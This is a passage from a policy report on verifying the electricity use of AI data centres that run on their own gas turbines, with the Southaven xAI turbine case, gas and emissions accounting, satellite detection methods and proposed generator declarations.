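Mississippi issued that permit, for 41 permanent turbines, in March 2026, but construction ran late and the temporary fleet kept growing. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* records 69 temporary turbines. By August their combined capacity was 1,771 MW. Under the order, announced on 30 July, the company would begin retiring them on 18 August, but some may run up to five months past their original deadline (Rozier, 2026, *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*). The company also agreed to emissions monitoring (Hardiman, 2026, *SpaceXAI agrees to emissions monitoring for MS power plant*).

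In February the NAACP gave notice that it would sue. On 30 October a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, ruling among other things that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), which relays CNBC's report. She has not yet decided whether the company broke the law. Ireland (2026) reports in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* that in November the state's permit board upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines.

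The case is encouraging for verifiers because private groups with aircraft, drones and cameras exposed turbines that official statements had left out. But at Colossus 1 this took them more than nine months from the first installations, even though the site was conspicuous and its location was public knowledge. The groups also learned only how many turbines were running, not how much electricity the turbines produced.

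### Following the fuel

Energy is still conserved when a site leaves the grid, so a verifier can measure it at other points.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it says about electricity | Could a state withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas deliveries | Gas supplier | Output to within about 15% if the turbines' efficiency is uncertain | Yes |
| Generator output | Plant operator | Output to within 0.5% or better, if the meter is sound | Yes |
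| Air permit | Environmental regulator | Number and type of turbines allowed | Yes |
| Nitrogen oxide seen from space | Space agencies and researchers | Rough output of a very large plant, if its pollution controls are known | Not if another country has a suitable satellite |
| Thermal images | Whoever flies the camera | Which turbines are running | From aircraft, but not from satellites |
| Visible cooling equipment | Satellite companies | Capacity, usually to within a factor of 1.4 | No, unless the equipment is hidden |

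Gas is the closest substitute for the electricity bill, because a supplier meters it and wants to be paid. The volume a plant needs is

gas = electricity / (efficiency × energy per cubic meter)

If the campus drew a steady 100 MW from gas turbines, it would use 2.4 million kWh a day. A plausible efficiency for turbines that do not reuse their exhaust heat is 35%. A cubic meter of natural gas holds about 10.7 kWh, so the turbines would burn about 640,000 cubic meters a day, which normally requires a substantial pipeline. A liter of diesel holds roughly as much energy as a cubic meter of gas, so a diesel plant of the same efficiency would need around twenty tanker trucks a day.

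A good gas meter is accurate to about 1%, but the turbines' efficiency is harder to determine because it varies with the model, the weather and the load. If a verifier knew only that efficiency was between 30% and 40%, the same gas could have produced anything from 86 to 114 MW. That uncertainty of ±14 MW is enough to run almost 9,000 H100s with their cooling. With a class 0.2 electricity meter, the uncertainty was only 125 H100s.

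In June the campus used 59,000 MWh, which would require 15.8 million cubic meters of gas if the turbines ran at 35% efficiency. If the gas company's meter showed 17 million, the extra gas could have generated about 4,700 MWh, enough to run roughly 4,000 undeclared H100s for the month. But the campus would also have burned that much gas with no undeclared chips if the turbines ran at 32.4% efficiency. Inspectors could not tell which had happened from the gas bill alone, so they would have to test the turbines at several levels of output or meter the electricity directly.

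The supplier's independence is also limited, because a state can order a gas company to withhold or falsify its records, as it can an electric utility. Imported gas offers some protection because the exporting country meters it at the border, but that reading is the total for everyone who uses the pipeline. A data center that owns a gas well would have no outside supplier.

### Records of the generators

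The most accurate measurement comes from an electricity meter on each generator's output. If the verifier owns or seals the meter, inspectors can draw up the same balance as they would for grid electricity. The operator's own meter may be just as precise, but its readings are part of the operator's declaration and can't independently confirm it.

Such a meter could also help identify training. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) modeled a data center running on gas turbines alone and found that the turbines' output followed the AI load. Because the generators serve no other customers, the regular power swings of training should be at least as clear there as at a utility's meter, unless batteries smooth them.

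Governments already collect some generator records. Parshall, discussing large factories that generate their own power, notes that American power plants report their generation monthly and that the grid operator meters any electricity they export. He estimates that about fifty American industrial sites use an average of 150 MW or more, and that around half of them supply their own power. By his estimate, each of the fifty could hide a 20,000-chip cluster drawing 32 MW within about a fifth of its load.

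Such a site could free up 32 MW by exporting less electricity or making less of its product. The grid operator would see the fall in exports, and lower production would show up in industrial statistics and emissions reports. Parshall concludes that inspectors can still scrutinize a site with its own generators by looking for the missing power in the site's energy accounts instead of on the utility's meter.

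This is persuasive for an old refinery or steel mill with years of records. A new data center with its own turbines may have no history, no exports and no product that anyone can count. Monthly generation reports would still help if plants with no grid connection must also file them. But the operator fills them in, so they need to be checked against the gas supplier's figures.

### Emissions and heat

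An air permit is often the earliest record of a private power plant, and in the United States it is usually public. It lists each turbine and its emission limits. However, it describes what the operator may build, which can differ from what is on the site. At Southaven in August 2026, the permit covered 41 permanent turbines, while 69 temporary ones stood on the site.

Gauld and colleagues measured the plant's pollution from space. They used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that maps nitrogen dioxide over the contiguous United States every hour, with pixels of about 2 by 4.5 km. Average nitrogen dioxide levels within 10 km of the plant were 50% higher in April to July 2026 than in the same months of 2025. A public power station nearby emitted far too little to explain the increase.

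To estimate the plant's output of nitrogen oxides, the researchers averaged two weeks of satellite images at a time, rotating each so that the wind always blew in the same direction. They tested the method on seven power stations with monitors in their stacks. The satellite estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, so the researchers corrected for that. They first detected a plume at Southaven in December 2025, when emissions were about 530 kg an hour. Emissions averaged 870 ± 165 kg an hour after February 2026.

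That is about 19 times what the permitted plant should emit, which shows both the value of the method and its weakness. As of late July, only 14 of the 69 temporary turbines had the catalytic equipment that removes most nitrogen oxides. If all of them had it, they could generate the same electricity with too little pollution for the satellite to detect. A verifier therefore cannot convert a measurement of nitrogen oxides into megawatts without knowing what pollution controls the turbines have.

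The method also works only for very large plants. Gauld and colleagues estimate that turbines without the catalytic equipment emit 0.93 grams per kWh, assuming the turbines ran at full capacity. At that rate, a 100 MW campus would emit 93 kg an hour, less than half the random error in a single two-week estimate. Similar hourly instruments cover Europe and much of Asia, but elsewhere researchers would have to rely on satellites that pass over less often.

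Carbon dioxide emissions track fuel use more closely than nitrogen oxide emissions do, because the catalysts that remove nitrogen oxides do not remove carbon dioxide. Burning enough gas to generate a steady 100 MW would release about 1,240 tonnes of carbon dioxide a day. A monitor in the stack could measure this, but the operator normally owns the monitor, and calculating the electricity generated would still require knowing the turbines' efficiency. The monitoring agreed at Southaven could make that plant a useful test of how closely emissions and generation records match.

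Waste heat is the hardest evidence to eliminate. A data center turns the electricity it uses into heat, whatever the source, and a power plant on the same site adds its own heat. At 35% efficiency, the plant must burn fuel at a rate of 286 MW to generate 100 MW of electricity. The other 186 MW is lost as heat, mainly in the turbines' exhaust, so the campus would give off almost three times as much heat as one supplied by the grid.

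Measuring that heat from a distance is difficult because the temperature of an exhaust or a roof also depends on airflow, wind and sunshine. The Memphis images showed only whether turbines were running. The Federation of American Scientists suggests further research with thermal satellites such as HotSat-2, which launched in March 2026 and can distinguish features as small as 3.5 meters. That resolution may be enough to identify a running chiller plant or substation, but the study did not test this.

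Satellites can pass over a state even if it keeps foreign aircraft out of its airspace. For underground sites, *How to Catch a GPU* mentions sensors that detect the noise and vibration of machinery. These sensors have to be close to the suspected site, so they can help confirm a lead but can't be used to search a whole country. Damping the vibration could also defeat them.

### Estimating capacity from above

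Analysts can also estimate a data center's power from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI counts the cooling towers and chillers in satellite images and calculates how much heat they could remove. This works equally well for grid and off-grid sites, since the computers need the same cooling either way.

The Federation of American Scientists study compared this method with public records for Colossus 1. Epoch AI's calculations gave a range of about 200 to 500 MW, which includes the published capacity of 300 MW, but the top of the range is two and a half times the bottom. Epoch AI expects most of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but even then the method could put a site whose computers draw 100 MW anywhere between 71 and 140 MW. The comparison was also not fully independent, because the study's author had helped to annotate Epoch AI's images.

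Substations can narrow the estimate. Two substations at Colossus 1 looked about the same size, and the utility had published a planned capacity of 150 MW for one of them. The study inferred 150 MW for the other, which the utility's plans later confirmed. This inference depended on the published figure, and a substation's capacity does not include power from turbines that bypass it.

Counting turbines gives a less reliable estimate of a site's consumption. At Southaven, the turbines' combined rating was almost twice what the computers needed. Some may have been spares or not yet in service, and the researchers found that emissions lagged behind the installed capacity. The verifier can treat the turbines' total rating as an upper limit on what they generate, but must make sure that no other plant supplies the site.

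Satellite images are better evidence of construction progress than company announcements. Khazna, a company in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structure of its planned 100 MW data center in Ajman was complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was still nearing completion in August. A verifier could also compare images with an owner's declarations to check an opening date or detect that a site is growing faster than the owner says.

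The method misses some facilities and misjudges the size of others. Some of Amazon's designs have no clearly visible cooling equipment, and a private power plant may be too far from the building for an analyst to connect the two. Epoch AI's catalog, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. The four small data centers that the satellite classifier missed had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding even large data centers without a lead.

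### Does off-grid supply defeat power monitoring?

Koopmanschap and Barten call active concealment "relatively straightforward at any scale" because an operator can generate power off the grid. Off-grid generation keeps that electricity out of utility records, but it does not necessarily make the facility itself easy to hide. They consider a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to conceal, though they would not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

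Parshall's view that generating power off the grid moves the evidence elsewhere is convincing for a large private site in a country whose authorities cooperate. A 100 MW campus needs a gas supply, a permit and a row of turbines, and each gives officials a reason to ask what the electricity is for. But he makes the argument only in a footnote about industrial plants, and he leaves off-grid supply in general to future work.

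The argument is much weaker against a state that wants to hide its own data center, because the gas company, the environmental regulator and the statistics office may all answer to that government. Foreign verifiers would have to rely on satellite images, emissions and heat. They might find an unexplained power plant and estimate its size, but they could not calculate a balance accurate enough to reveal a few thousand extra chips.

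Off-grid supply is also a serious problem for detecting small clusters. A 16-chip cluster drawing 26 kW from a generator with 30% efficiency would need about 200 cubic meters of gas a day, which would not stand out at a laundry or a small factory. The cluster's consumption would be missing from electricity records and leave no obvious trace elsewhere. Parshall's estimates of how many inspections it takes to find such clusters would then be too low, because his list of possible hosts is based on sites' electricity use.

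### Declaring generators

Declarations should cover generators as well as grid connections. Otherwise a company could replace a 100 MW connection with 100 MW of turbines and drop out of a register of large utility customers without removing any chips. A threshold in megawatts should apply to the total from both sources.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that American data centers report their power sources and backup systems, including generators, along with their computing and cooling loads. The AI Now Institute wants monthly public reports of all electricity use as a condition of local approval, including whether a site exceeds the amount its utility agreed to supply. A site without a utility has no agreed amount to compare against, so the declaration also needs to include the generators' capacity.

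If the 100 MW campus ran entirely on gas, its June declaration might include these figures.

| Item | Declared figure | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines installed | Five, rated at 30 MW each | Satellite images and site visits |
| Electricity generated | 59,000 MWh | Sealed meter on each generator |
| Gas delivered | 15.8 million cubic meters | Gas supplier's meter |
| Carbon dioxide emitted | 30,500 tonnes | Monitors in the stacks |
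| Average efficiency | 35% | Tests of the turbines |

An operator hiding some of the electricity would have to change several of these figures consistently, and different organizations hold the evidence for them. The sealed generator meters matter most because they avoid the uncertainty about efficiency. The gas and emissions figures would mainly help show whether a generator is missing from the list.

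The rules would also have to close the gaps that appeared in Memphis. An operator should declare a generator before first running it, even if it is on a trailer and will stay for less than a year. A power plant that mainly serves one data center should count as part of that site, regardless of who owns it or which side of a border it is on. Operators should also declare backup generators. If those at the campus could carry its full load, they would generate 2,400 MWh in a single day, eighty times what the operator declared for all of June.
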